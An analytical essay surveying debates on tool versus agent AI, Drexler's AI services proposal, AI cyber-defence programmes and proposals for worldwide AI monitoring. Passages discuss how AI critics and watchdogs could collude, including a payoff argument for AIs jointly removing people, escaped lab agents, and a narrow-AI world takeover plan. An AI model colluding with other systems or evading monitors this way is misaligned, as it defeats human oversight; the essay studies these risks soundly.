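One commenter on Armstrong's post argued that a tool told to do a limited job and stop would violate those instructions if it created an agent with a lasting goal. Someone answered that a tool could suggest a plan and stop as instructed, and the plan could still be one that makes it an agent. The commenter was unconvinced, and pointed out that Google Maps does not give you the route to Timbuktu when you ask for Tunbridge Wells.

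That is true of Google Maps because it can only answer with routes. A general planner can also answer "write this program" or "give this system access to your accounts". Armstrong's argument therefore applies to tools that plan over a wide range of actions, and much less to a program that predicts the weather or scans messages for malicious code.

The record does not really test his mechanism, because developers already wanted to sell agents and did not need their tools to persuade them. Another commenter came closer to what happened by asking how anyone would keep people from making a tool more of an agent when each small step seemed like a good idea at the time.

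### Does dividing the work cost performance?

Developers would have less reason to build general agents if a collection of bounded services could do the work just as well. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Ngo doubts that services weak enough to be safe could compete with general agents.

Ngo accepts that a general AI might have separate parts, but he doubts that people will specify or even understand the role of each part, as Drexler's safety argument requires. We do not know how the best cognitive structures work, so Ngo expects systems that learn their own structure to outperform systems whose structure we design. People also use mostly the same faculties for all their tasks. If many services need similar faculties, it is more efficient to put those faculties in one system. And if that system can learn new tasks as quickly as people do, nobody has to keep training new services.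 Ngo thinks that a system with both features would be the general agent that safety researchers worry about.

Shah made a more specific prediction about end-to-end training, in which developers train a whole system on the final result instead of designing and joining its parts. He argued that for any task, a single integrated system will outperform a structured collection of services once it has enough data, computation and model capacity. With less of these, the structured system usually performs better, and harder tasks require more of them. He pointed to computer vision and language processing, where integrated systems had already overtaken structured ones. He therefore expected structured systems to handle the most complex tasks at any given time, and integrated systems to gradually take those tasks over.

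His claim covers performance on examples like those a system trained on. Shah agreed that structured systems would cope better with unfamiliar examples.

Drexler replied by email that a broad set of tasks has no single end result to train on. He also thought that distant skills, such as organic synthesis, celestial mechanics, ancient Greek and traffic planning, need few direct links between them, so little should be lost by separating them. In his view, unified agents seem simpler only because their complexity is hidden inside an opaque box. Whatever mechanisms combine skills inside the box could also combine separate services. The services could exchange strings of numbers that people cannot read, and developers could jointly train services that often work together.

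Shah suspected that the links only look sparse because of the limits of human minds, though he admitted he did not know how to argue for this. His better objection is that if services exchange unreadable information and train together, people can no longer tell what each service knows or notice when one behaves maliciously. Drexler's remedy for the loss of performance would therefore remove much of the transparency that made services attractive.

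Another participant in the discussion suggested training one network to play a Mario game and another to translate Greek, then connecting their internal layers to see how strong the connections become. Weak connections would support Drexler's view.

Today's language models show that one network can handle chemistry, Greek and programming, but they don't show how much each skill benefits from the others. Drexler could be right that the links between skills are sparse and still be wrong about what developers will build, because one large training run may be cheaper than thousands of separate ones.

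### What language models changed

Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI forecasting, made this argument about cost in 2023. He had understood Drexler's report to mean that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task, though he allowed that Drexler may not have intended this. Developers instead began to train foundation models, which learn from a very wide range of material and need only a little more training for a particular task.

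Barnett illustrates the difference with invented numbers. Suppose automating one task costs $1 trillion. Automating a thousand tasks separately would cost $1,000 trillion, so companies would start with the most profitable and slowly work through the rest. Now suppose a general model costs $999 billion and adapting it to each task costs another $1 billion. The first task still costs $1 trillion, but all thousand cost only about $2 trillion. Companies would go fairly quickly from automating almost nothing to automating almost everything.

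According to Barnett, specialisation survives because large general models are expensive to run. Once a company has adapted one to translation, it can compress the model and discard abilities that translation does not need. He doubts this would make sense for a chief executive's job, which benefits from very broad ability.

Most specialised systems would then be built on a handful of base models. Barnett notes that a flaw in a base model could spread to systems throughout the economy, but that having only a few developers would make the models easier to control. He thinks the two effects roughly cancel out. Sharing a base model is worse for a watchdog than this suggests, because a watchdog built on the same model as the agent may miss exactly the errors the agent makes. A single flaw could then defeat several safeguards at once.

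Drexler revisited his report in the same year and wrote that language models were very different from anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single general technology was now providing translation, medical answers and computer code. He still thought his basic framework fitted well because developers used further training and prompts to give general models focused roles, and he believed that generality made such specialisation easier.

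He also pointed out that language models acquire broad knowledge without acting in the world. They learn by predicting text that other people chose, which counts against the stronger forms of Gwern's claim about intelligence. But much of that text describes people pursuing goals, and Gwern notes that GPT-3, an early language model, could imitate agents well after training only on prediction. A developer who trains a tool this way also gets much of what an agent needs.

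Drexler conceded that general agents might be easier to reach than he had thought, and that their development now seemed likely. He also conceded that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that unified agents are more complex than services. He still knew of no persuasive argument that powerful unified agents are more valuable. But developers do not need such an argument if the general model comes first and turning it into an agent takes little extra work.

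### Where specialists lead and where general models have replaced them

Separately trained specialist systems have done best in fields such as chess, protein structure prediction and weather forecasting. Chess programs have been stronger than any human for many years. In a chess tournament for general models that Kaggle held in August 2025, Kimi K2 lost all four games of its match because it could not find legal moves. Newer models may well play better, but a general model needs far more computation to reach a standard that a small chess program passed long ago.

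AlphaFold scored a median of 92.4 out of 100 in the 2020 round of CASP, a blind test of protein structure prediction. Google DeepMind's weather model GenCast beat the leading European ensemble forecast on 97.2 per cent of 1,320 measures, according to a December 2024 paper in *Nature*. The European forecast came from a physical simulation, so the result does not compare a specialised AI model with a general one. Researchers have had little reason to run that comparison, since a chatbot is an unlikely tool for forecasting global weather.

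In all of these fields the input has a fixed form, such as a chessboard, a chain of amino acids or a grid of measurements. There is plenty of data, or a program can generate it by playing against itself, and anyone can score the answer. A system built for one of these fields would gain little from knowing about history or law.

In competition mathematics, however, a general model outscored specialised systems a year after they competed. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's specialised systems AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 points out of 42. People first translated the problems into a formal language, and the systems took up to three days on some of them. A year later, a version of the company's general model Gemini scored 35, working directly from the ordinary wording and finishing within the contest's time limit of 4.5 hours. Gemini was still a general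 language model, but it was not wholly unspecialised, because Google DeepMind had given it extra mathematical material and some advice about Olympiad problems.

Programming offers a more direct comparison. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a specialised system the company built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, with hand-designed strategies for generating and selecting solutions. The system improved on its base model and placed in the 49th percentile under contest rules. OpenAI's later general model o3 reached the gold medal standard on the same problems without those strategies.

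Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had not built as a translator, was in the top group for nine of eleven language pairs in the human evaluation at the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation. Another strong entry, from the translation company Unbabel, was a general language model with further training for translation. Drexler used translation as his main example of a bounded task that benefits from wide knowledge. He was right that it benefits, but developers now get that knowledge from general models.

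Shah's prediction has therefore done well in mathematics, programming and translation, where problems are stated in ordinary language or code and many kinds of knowledge can help. The evidence is much weaker for tasks with a narrow, fixed form. Most of the evidence also comes from contests and standard tests, where the problems resemble the training material and Shah's claim was always strongest.

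### How far developers and firms have moved to agents

In 2023, the forum question *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* asked who had been right in 2012, and the answers were divided. One commenter thought both sides had been fairly wrong, because AI systems had become much more general than supporters of tool AI expected but remained "extremely non-agentic". On a second forum, a commenter answering the same question credited Karnofsky with foreseeing something like the generative AI boom, but thought Gwern was winning in the end because developers were turning these systems into agents as fast as they could.

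A third commenter said he would count himself as very wrong if, after five more years, nobody had coordinated to slow agents down and the best systems were still basically autocomplete, could not carry out long series of actions without people, and could not learn as they went.

The five years are not over, but the part about long series of actions is already settled. The research organisation METR estimates the length of task that an AI system can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. A later correction lowered some recent values by up to 20 per cent, which is small compared with this increase. In May 2026 METR reported at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, about the limit of what METR's tasks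 could measure.

Companies pursued agents on purpose. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book warning against superintelligence, quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote in January 2025 that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year. Microsoft devoted its 2025 developer conference to the "age of AI agents", and Google announced agents that could learn a task from one demonstration. Such a website would naturally collect these statements, but the companies did make them, and intended them for investors and customers.

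Customers used AI agents less than company announcements suggested. In McKinsey's 2025 survey on the state of AI, 23 per cent of respondents said their organisations were scaling up an AI agent system somewhere in the business, and another 39 per cent said they had begun experimenting. No more than 10 per cent were scaling agents in any single business function, such as marketing or software engineering. Many organisations were trying agents, but they used them far less extensively than Anthropic later did internally.

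Yudkowsky and Gwern made the better forecast about demand for agents. Developers built agents as soon as agents worked, and firms started buying them while they were still unreliable. Karnofsky was right that a very capable system could exist for a time that only answered questions. That stage lasted a few years, until developers gave the same models access to tools and let them act on their own. Any plan that depends on the world keeping to tool AI needs a way to make developers comply, which the proposed bans and treaties try to provide.

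### Is watching a task for specialists?

Monitoring systems could still be narrow in a world full of agents. In the discussion of Drexler's report, one commenter suggested that an "AI police" service would be less effective than police that were agents themselves. Another thought this likely because a service, unlike an agent, is bounded by definition. Someone replied that checking surveillance for broken rules is quite a bounded task, which people were already automating with narrow systems.

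They may have been thinking of different parts of the job. Checking whether a program has contacted a forbidden address is a bit like checking whether a chess move is legal. The record has a fixed form and the question has a definite answer, so a simple program can do the check with little computing power and can't be persuaded to change its answer. Judging whether a change to training code will weaken the next model's safeguards is more like programming or translation. The watchdog has to understand the code, its purpose, and what an innocent engineer might have written instead. General models now do better than narrow ones on work of this kind.

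Watching an agent also differs from all the contests above because the agent can choose what the watchdog sees, and can look for behaviour unlike anything in the watchdog's training. Shah's concession about unfamiliar examples suggests that a structured system might hold up better here than an integrated one, even where the integrated one scores higher on ordinary tests. Nobody in that exchange offered evidence involving an opponent trying to get past the system.

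Such evidence is hard to collect. A chess program's loss is obvious, but an intrusion that a watchdog misses may never be discovered, so developers have fewer examples to train on and know less about how well the watchdog works. None of the comparisons in chess, weather, mathematics or translation can supply the missing evidence. Developers who need a watchdog with broad knowledge will probably adapt a general model, because that is the cheapest way to get the knowledge. They will then have to find out whether it shares the weaknesses of the agents it is meant to watch.

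## Preparing strong defences before general agents arrive

Drexler expected somebody to build a general agent anyway, so his 2019 report also considers how people could share a world with one that does not care about their values. He argues that AI services can reach a superintelligent level before any general agent exists, and that people can use those services to strengthen their defences. He calls this preparation unopposed because, for a time, no hostile superintelligence will be working against people. In his view, a general agent that appears later then has to operate in a world that is ready for it.

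Each service in this plan would have a narrow task but do it far better than any human expert. One might design sensors, and another might look for weaknesses in a power grid. The defenders would therefore have tools as capable as the agent, more of them, and a head start. The doubts are whether they would get the head start and whether they could trust the tools.

### What defenders would do with the time

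Drexler would begin with a design contest, run in simulation, in which one set of AI services invents attacks and another designs defences. The simulations should err in the attackers' favour, perhaps by allowing weapons that might not work in reality. The defenders get far more equipment, because a whole civilisation could pay for it. The aim is to find out what the defenders need to win by an ample margin. Drexler wants the contest to explore nearly everything that technology could ever do, at least as designs, so that little a later agent does would come as a surprise.

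The defenders then build the systems that did well, before anyone needs them and with resources to spare. They also monitor the physical world. Drexler relies on this surveillance only to put a reliable upper limit on what untrusted actors could physically do, not to reveal what an agent wants or plans. This seems much easier than reading an agent's thoughts, since an agent may have trouble hiding a factory even if it can hide its plans perfectly.

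The remaining measure is physical security, which keeps those capabilities from becoming a threat. A crude version would harshly limit the physical resources anyone could hold. Drexler thinks well-designed measures could be milder, though he leaves open who would run them and how to hold the operators accountable.

In such a world, Drexler argues, an agent could be superintelligent and still have no "superpowers". The word comes from Bostrom, who listed six: improving one's own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic production. By Bostrom's definition, an agent has a superpower only if it far exceeds the rest of civilisation combined in that area, so at most one agent can have a given superpower at a time. Drexler concludes that a superpower depends on the situation as much as on the agent. An agent that could break into any computer in 2019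 would have had the hacking superpower then, but would not have it in a world where equally capable services had already repaired those computers. Drexler notes that some operating systems already come with mathematical proofs of security.

Defenders with equal ability would still be at a disadvantage, because they have to protect every target while an attacker needs only one weak one. Drexler expects superior resources to make up the difference. They might be enough against an army of machines, which somebody has to build and supply, but might not be against an engineered virus, which is cheap to make and copies itself. He calls his account an abstract sketch and does not estimate how large the advantage in resources would have to be.

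The design contest also carries a risk. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), Drexler writes that the best testing would use superintelligent systems inside sealed simulators to search for military strategies for achieving destruction and power. Optimising such a service would only improve its planning, but somebody could steal its plans even if the service itself were harmless.

### Watchers that nobody has to trust

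The plan needs many very capable systems, and people may be unable to establish that any one of them is honest. Drexler thinks people can still rely on the systems as a group if several compete to give good answers and others compete to find faults in those answers. He recalls that Minsky urged him to publish this idea around 1990.

In the 2025 version, AI models compete to propose and criticise plans, and people choose among the plans with advice from other systems. Specialised agents carry out parts of the chosen plan, and separate systems monitor the results. The systems could collude, for example if every critic kept quiet about a plan that would give AI systems control. Drexler lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder.

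| Collusion is easier when | Collusion is harder when |
|---|---|
| Few systems have to take part | Many systems have to take part |
| It works even if some of them defect | A single defector can ruin it |
| The systems have similar histories and objectives | They have different histories and opposed objectives |
| Any two of them can communicate | Information passes through a few fixed channels |
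| They meet repeatedly and see each other's choices | Each makes one choice that the others mostly cannot see |
| They all know that these conditions hold | They lack shared knowledge of their situation |

He argues that developers have practical reasons to choose the right-hand column anyway. Several different critics catch more mistakes than one. A fixed model with no memory of earlier questions gives more stable results, and it has no record of past favours to return. A system can check the strength of a bridge without information about who else is checking it.

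Suppose that each critic independently has a one in ten chance of reporting a deception. With 20 critics, the chance that none reports it is about 12 per cent, and with 50 it is about 0.5 per cent. These figures assume independence, but critics built on the same base model would have the similar histories that Drexler wanted to avoid.

Yudkowsky rejected the argument when Drexler presented it on LessWrong. He wrote that if twenty entities much smarter than people can all do better by cooperating, it is hubris to think people can get them to defect. The systems could predict one another's reasoning and cooperate with any that were likely enough to do the same, but people could not join because they cannot predict the systems that well.

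Some commenters hoped that rivalry would stop AI systems from cooperating against people, since two agents that each want the universe are enemies. Another participant answered that rivals can still have a common interest. Suppose each system values control of the future at 1 and anything else at 0. If people stay in charge, both get 0. If the systems first remove the people and then toss a coin for control, each can expect 0.5. The incentive to cooperate disappears only if every outcome is exactly as bad for one system as it is good for the other, even the outcome in which people shut them both down. Yudkowsky allowed that two systems with precisely opposite goals might betray each other, but he did not think current training gives developers nearly enough control over goals to build such a pair.

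This calculation assumes that the critics care who controls the future. The critics Drexler proposes are question-answering systems whose tasks end with the answer, and if their goals end there as well, they would gain nothing from a share of that control. He also claims that collusion would be a losing strategy for self-interested systems, because each would realise that some of the others might be adversarial judges. This stronger claim depends on the systems being unable to identify or predict one another, which becomes less likely as they become more capable. Developers can already test part of the claim by checking whether models shield one another.

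Drexler says he only needs to show that some arrangement would prevent collusion, so describing one that would fail does not refute him. His logic is sound, but people who want to rely on a group of superintelligent watchers need to know which arrangement works and how to tell that it does. One commenter who found Drexler persuasive thought that preventing collusion would take careful design and a large group, and that two very capable systems set against each other would almost certainly collude.

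Yudkowsky also objected to the job itself, because systems that look for deception in one another have to reason about minds, opponents and deception, which is the knowledge a dangerous AI would need most. He would prefer, as the less hopeless option, a single system that thinks about one engineering problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts thinking about minds at all. A watchdog can't be restricted this way, because it has to think about other minds to do its job.

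He was willing to believe that people could keep fairly weak systems from cooperating, but asked what those systems could do to stop stronger ones from destroying the world six months later. Drexler answered that the weaker systems could excel at engineering, planning and simulated combat, and that defenders would have the first move. He described this as "reinforcing the table and bolting it to the floor" so that nobody could overturn it.

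### Whether there would be an unopposed period

Dai could not see where the time to prepare these defences would come from. Drexler argues that superintelligent services can exist before general agents, but that would be true whether they arrived ten years earlier or one day earlier. The plan requires the gap between the arrival of the services and the arrival of the first hostile general agent to be longer than the time defenders need. Drexler's arguments support, at most, the claim that there will be some gap.

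Dai suspected that *G* would be very small, because as soon as strong services exist, somebody can connect a few of them to make an agent, or ask them to design one. Drexler thought people would have no compelling reason to do this, because services can do anything an agent can. Dai replied that an agent would be extremely valuable to anyone who could use it to take over the world before the defences were ready, so the plan would give an ambitious person a reason to hurry.

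Shah guessed that Drexler would deny that such an agent could take over, because it would not be much more capable than the services everyone else had. Dai pointed out that, if so, ordinary police and armies could deal with it as they would with people who misuse services, so Drexler would not have needed to discuss special defences against agents. Shah replied that Drexler's later chapters mostly answer particular arguments. People, including Shah, had kept telling Drexler that an integrated agent would outperform services, and the chapter on defence describes what could follow if they were right.

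Shah gave one reason to expect a delay. The methods of the time produced systems that optimised over a limited period, and nobody knew how to make one that planned over the very long term. Dai asked why this breakthrough should come later than all the others that comprehensive services would require. Shah shared Drexler's intuition that it was fundamentally harder, but could not really say why. His example of a bounded planner connected to a bounded executor did not help, because he conceded that the dangerous subgoals would reappear in the plan.

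Shah and Dai agreed that the question was a crux and that Drexler's arguments were not strong enough to convince everyone. Shah then listed the chapters that he thought supported Drexler. Dai read most of them as showing only that agents would not come before services, not that they would come later. The one exception was a passage in which Drexler says that a general agent has to combine its abilities in a single, autonomous, self-modifying system, and that this adds complexity. Dai asked why this would add much complexity if someone could simply connect a planner to an executor and the internet. Shah replied that Drexler would probably not call the result a general agent, because nobody had trained the whole system towards one lasting goal.

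Dai found it plausible that strategic planning would be among the last services to arrive. That would delay general agents, but it would also delay the defences against them, because Drexler's design contest consists largely of strategic planning. A service that can plan the world's defence against every conceivable attack can also do an agent's planning. The preparations and the threat may therefore become possible at about the same time.

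There could still be a gap before general agents arrive if the people with the strongest systems kept them from everyone else and did not build a general agent themselves. The gap's length would depend on their secrecy and restraint rather than on how hard agents are to build. This scenario is now the more relevant one because Drexler conceded in 2023 that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

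### Automatic repair in the AI Cyber Challenge

Software security is a small test of the plan. Most large programs contain vulnerabilities, mistakes that an attacker can use to steal data or take control of a computer. Attackers and defenders can both use AI systems to find these mistakes, so defenders benefit from finding them first and repairing them in time.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, held a two-year competition for systems that do both without human help, with the final in August 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes how seven systems worked for about 143 hours on 53 challenges drawn from real open-source projects. The organisers had planted most of the flaws, and modelled many of them on old ones.

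Together the systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and patched 43 (68 per cent), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). At the semifinal a year earlier, the figures were 37 and 25 per cent. The systems also found 18 real flaws and supplied 11 patches for such flaws. Teams submitted patches in 45 minutes on average.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that this was the cost per success, and that a correct verdict on somebody else's bug report counted as a success. The seven competing teams spent about $359,000 in all, or roughly $8,300 for each planted flaw that at least one of them patched. That figure includes a lot of duplicated work, and it is still small compared with the damage a serious flaw can do.

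The quality of the patches is a bigger problem than their cost. Zhang and colleagues gave the 63 flaws, with inputs that triggered each one, to Claude Code, a general coding agent, and to a simple agent specialised in security patches. Both used the same underlying model. Claude Code produced 53 patches that passed every automatic test, but human reviewers rejected 20 of them, leaving 33 valid. The specialist produced 57, of which reviewers rejected 26, leaving 31. Some of the rejected patches stopped the crash without fixing its cause, for instance by cutting off an endless loop after a set number of rounds. Others introduced new mistakes. Among the finalists, the winner's patches were correct about 84 per cent of the time, and another team's only 23 per cent.

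A defender would also rely on automatic tests to repair software faster than people can read it. If more than a third of the patches that pass are wrong, somebody has to check them, and 45 minutes is no longer a good measure of how long a repair takes.

The ranking depended a lot on how reliably the systems ran. Team Atlanta won with nearly 80 per cent more points than the runner-up, mostly because its system kept running after the second- and third-placed systems had stopped. A standard technique called fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs until it fails, could find 34 of the 63 flaws on its own. The competing systems found 22 that fuzzing missed, and Zhang and colleagues credit language models for most of this improvement. They also concluded that a system that used only the basic techniques, but ran reliably, would have finished in the top three.

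None of the systems faced an opponent; they searched for planted flaws, which did not change in response. DARPA's earlier Cyber Grand Challenge, which ended in 2016, came closer to Drexler's design contest because its systems attacked one another and patched their own programs, though only on software written by the organisers for the contest. The 2025 result is good evidence that machines can remove existing flaws, but much weaker evidence of how they would perform against an attacker that adapts.

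Deploying the tools has been slower than building them. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux. Yet Theori, the company that came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five operators of critical infrastructure. Some operators did not see how the tools would work on their equipment, some thought their own staff were good enough, and others could not get permission. Many run customised machines on which patches are hard to test and may be impossible to install.

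### Giving defenders the strongest models first

In 2026 two AI companies tried to create something like Drexler's unopposed period. In April Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Anthropic and about 50 partners had used the model to find more than ten thousand serious software flaws by 22 May. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

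Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and its figures there show where the work piles up.

| Serious flaws in open-source projects, May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real flaws among those checked | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as serious | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | 530 |
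| Patched | 75 |

The 530 reports include some that Anthropic sent unchecked because maintainers asked for them. If the confirmed share holds for the rest, the scan had found almost 3,900 serious flaws, and maintainers had patched about 2 per cent of them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, finds the low number of patches strange and objects that Anthropic asks people to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic says the number was low because it was early in the usual 90-day repair period, it had probably missed some patches, and maintainers were overloaded. It also says that publishing details of unpatched flaws would endanger users. These explanations are reasonable, but without the details outsiders cannot check most of the claims. Anthropic has since said it will shift its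 support from finding flaws towards fixing them and getting the repaired software installed.

OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. OpenAI released GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted defenders in June, and set up a scheme with the security company Trail of Bits and others to help repair open-source software. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers found five exploitable flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code, and more than ten in their work on Safari.

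Of these results, the one from Pwn2Own is closest to what Drexler had in mind, because the defenders acted before the attackers. Pwn2Own is a contest in which security researchers demonstrate attacks on widely used software. Two days before the Berlin event, Mozilla patched a Firefox flaw that someone had found with GPT-5.5, and five of the six Firefox entries then withdrew. The timing suggests that this one patch blocked several attacks, though the entrants may have had other reasons for withdrawing.

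In August OpenAI added GPT-5.6-Cyber. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the company had by then used the model to find more than 400 flaws in the core of one popular operating system, and was still working with others to repair them. OpenAI later promised $1 billion in subsidised access for local governments, infrastructure operators, community banks and others with little money for security. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders’ Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) reported on 7 September that the commitment would last six months.

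### How long the lead lasts

A restricted release stops helping once attackers can get an equally good model elsewhere. The most likely source is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run privately and strip of its safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute has estimated that two leading open-weight models trail the best models by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If the same lag holds for Mythos Preview, attackers could download a comparable model between August and November 2026.

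Four months is plenty of time to deal with one flaw. According to Anthropic, a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average. When a patch is ready early, security researchers conventionally wait about another 45 days before publishing the flaw, so that users can install the patch. The total is about 59 days, well short of the lead of roughly 122 to 213 days. However, the 45-day convention doesn't measure how quickly people update their software, and a hospital with machines it cannot patch stays exposed however long the lead is.

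Dealing with many flaws at once is harder. If maintainers repair serious flaws one at a time, at two weeks each, and leave 45 days at the end for users to update, they can fix 5 flaws in a four-month lead and 12 in a seven-month lead. Anthropic's estimate works out to fewer than four serious flaws per project, so an average project could finish in time if someone reported all its flaws on the first day. Large projects that depend on a few volunteers probably could not.

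More people would change this considerably. Businesses that used another Anthropic product to scan and repair their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Mozilla fixed its 271 in a single release. Defenders who have paid staff and control their own software can use a lead of a few months. The next model then finds flaws that the last one missed, and they have to start patching again.

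The lead may also be shorter than the release dates suggest. Schneier denies that Mythos Preview is better at finding flaws than other models, and a researcher at Theori told Cybersecurity Dive that the former competitors had already been living in this world "for a while now". In Anthropic's favour, the UK institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of its simulated cyberattacks from start to finish. Finding a flaw and carrying out a long attack are different skills, so both sides could be right. But if cheaper public tools find most of the same flaws, attackers can use those tools too, and withholding one model gains defenders less time.

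These programmes also give defenders different tools from those in Drexler's plan. He imagined specialised services that would arrive before general agents. OpenAI made GPT-5.6-Cyber by training its general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, further on security work and making it less likely to refuse. On OpenAI's own test of advanced cyber requests, the new model completes 95 per cent and the general one 1.5 per cent. On another test, which involves finding flaws and writing a report, the specialised model does worse than the general one. Much of what defenders get is a capable general model that refuses less. OpenAI acknowledges that running models with fewer safeguards adds risk, from misuse and from the models themselves.

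When an open-weight model trails the leading model by several months, the lag measures how long criminals and hostile governments have to wait for something similar. It is a poor guide to the threat from a rogue agent, because an agent that escaped from a leading laboratory would not have to wait. It might also know about flaws that defenders had found but not yet repaired. OpenAI expanded Daybreak in August after its own agents had broken into Hugging Face, although it says that GPT-5.6-Cyber was not one of them. Repairs made before an escape would still hinder such an agent, but giving defenders early access to a laboratory's models does not put them ahead of an agent from the same laboratory.

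## Worldwide monitoring by limited AI, from the AI Nanny to chip tracking

If defenders cannot count on withstanding a hostile general agent, they have to stop people everywhere from building one for as long as such agents remain dangerous. No government can do that today. Some writers have proposed giving the job to an AI system strong enough to watch the whole world but too limited to become a danger itself. Under more recent proposals, monitors would track the specialised chips needed to train large models and leave most people and most software alone.

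### Goertzel's temporary guardian

*Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (Goertzel, 2011) describes a machine that would delay the singularity, the point at which AI improves so fast that nobody can predict what follows. Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought people could not halt technology or monitor it unaided, while mass destruction was becoming cheaper and easier. He expected a system that only kept things under control to be much easier to build than one that could bring about a good singularity. The delay would give people time to work on the harder problem.

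The nanny would be a general agent, about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have access to surveillance systems around the world and control a large force of robots. Its programmers would tell it to prevent any technology that threatened its work, and to help abolish disease and scarcity. They would also give it strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly changing its intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel admits is arbitrary.

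Goertzel answers many objections, including the concern that the nanny would become a dictator. He replies that corruption by power is a feature of human psychology, and that a system built to pursue certain goals has no reason to change them. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power whatever their goals. Goertzel thinks this holds for systems that compete with rivals of similar strength, and that the nanny would have no such rivals.

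The reply to Omohundro is weak. The nanny would have no rivals only because its job includes preventing them for two centuries, so it would have to seek power and suppress competitors anyway. If the programmers had described one of its other goals badly, it would use that power to pursue the wrong goal. Goertzel wants the nanny to stay open to the possibility that it has misunderstood its goals, but he concedes that it could misunderstand this instruction too. He also offers only "Oops" in answer to his own scenario in which someone discovers a fatal flaw shortly after people switch the nanny on, when they can no longer undo it.

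Althaus's *LINK* (2011) brought the AI Nanny proposal to LessWrong, where Vladimir Nesov commented that it seemed "even harder" than Friendly AI, Yudkowsky's name for a superintelligence with goals people can accept. He said that the usual difficulties applied about as strongly, and that the nanny also had to carry out one specific wish. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon raised much the same problem in 2012, arguing that anyone who could make such a nanny safe would already have solved most of the alignment problem.

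Goertzel assumed that programmers could write the nanny's goals into it explicitly. He acknowledged that this might be harder if they understood only weakly how the system represented the world. He was thinking of an AI that copied the human brain, but the description fits today's large neural networks rather well.

### Turchin's nanny without a superhuman mind

In *Narrow AI Nanny*, Turchin accepts that a superintelligent nanny would bring back all the control problems, and tries to get worldwide control without one. He assumes that nobody knows how to make a self-improving superintelligence safe. Nuclear engineering standards would then rule out building one, but no authority can stop everyone from trying. He also thinks people need powerful AI to prevent other catastrophes, such as engineered pandemics. He therefore proposes a system without general intelligence that gets its power from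 huge amounts of data and other resources.

Such a system could police the world only if its owner already controlled the world. Turchin therefore looks for ways in which narrow AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for a takeover. His historical model is the machine that helped the Allies break the German Enigma cipher in the Second World War, which did only one job but gave them a large advantage in information. A modern equivalent would probably combine several narrow systems for tasks such as analysing intelligence, breaking codes, planning strategy and designing weapons. He expects it to come from the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, which could add AI to the money, sensors, secret data and weapons it already has.

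The country would also have to know that it was ahead. In 1947 the Soviet Union hinted that the secret of the atomic bomb was already out, which left the size of the American lead uncertain. Turchin's attacker would therefore first seek "informational dominance", the ability to read its opponents' secrets while keeping its own. Codebreakers already have some of this ability when an enemy keeps using a broken code, apparently unaware that it has been broken. Turchin thinks any advantage from narrow AI might last no more than a year.

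Within that year, the leading country would take over the world and set up what he calls AI Police. The AI Police would find the researchers and companies able to build dangerous AI, install monitoring in every such research centre, and try to predict who was about to break the rules. The new authority would then ban advanced AI or let it develop slowly on a safer path. A system that already reads everyone's secrets could be used for this work directly, but a country whose system had won a nuclear confrontation would quickly need to invent another.

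Turchin says he does not recommend the plan, and that "there is nothing good" about it. It amounts to starting a war against the whole world without an overwhelming advantage, and an attacker that overestimated its lead could cause a world war. He would much prefer a United Nations committee that countries set up peacefully, though he thinks it too would need AI Police. Yet he concludes that the plan could be the only chance of stopping a hostile superintelligence.

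Narrow AI is only one part of this plan, which also needs nuclear weapons, a secret service and a willingness to use both. Turchin's guess about who would lead in AI has not held up well. A reader who had worked in cryptography told him that the US National Security Agency was generally thought to be 20 to 30 years ahead of public research in cryptography, but saw no reason to believe it had a similar lead in AI. Companies have since built the strongest known AI systems, which are general rather than narrow.

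### Whether a safe system could stop the others

Yudkowsky argues in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* that no AI can be both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop everyone else from building AI that could destroy the world. He expects that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five others will be able to too. The leader would therefore have to use its AI to prevent the others from ever gaining that ability. People usually call this a "pivotal act", and a "weak" one if a harmless system could perform it.

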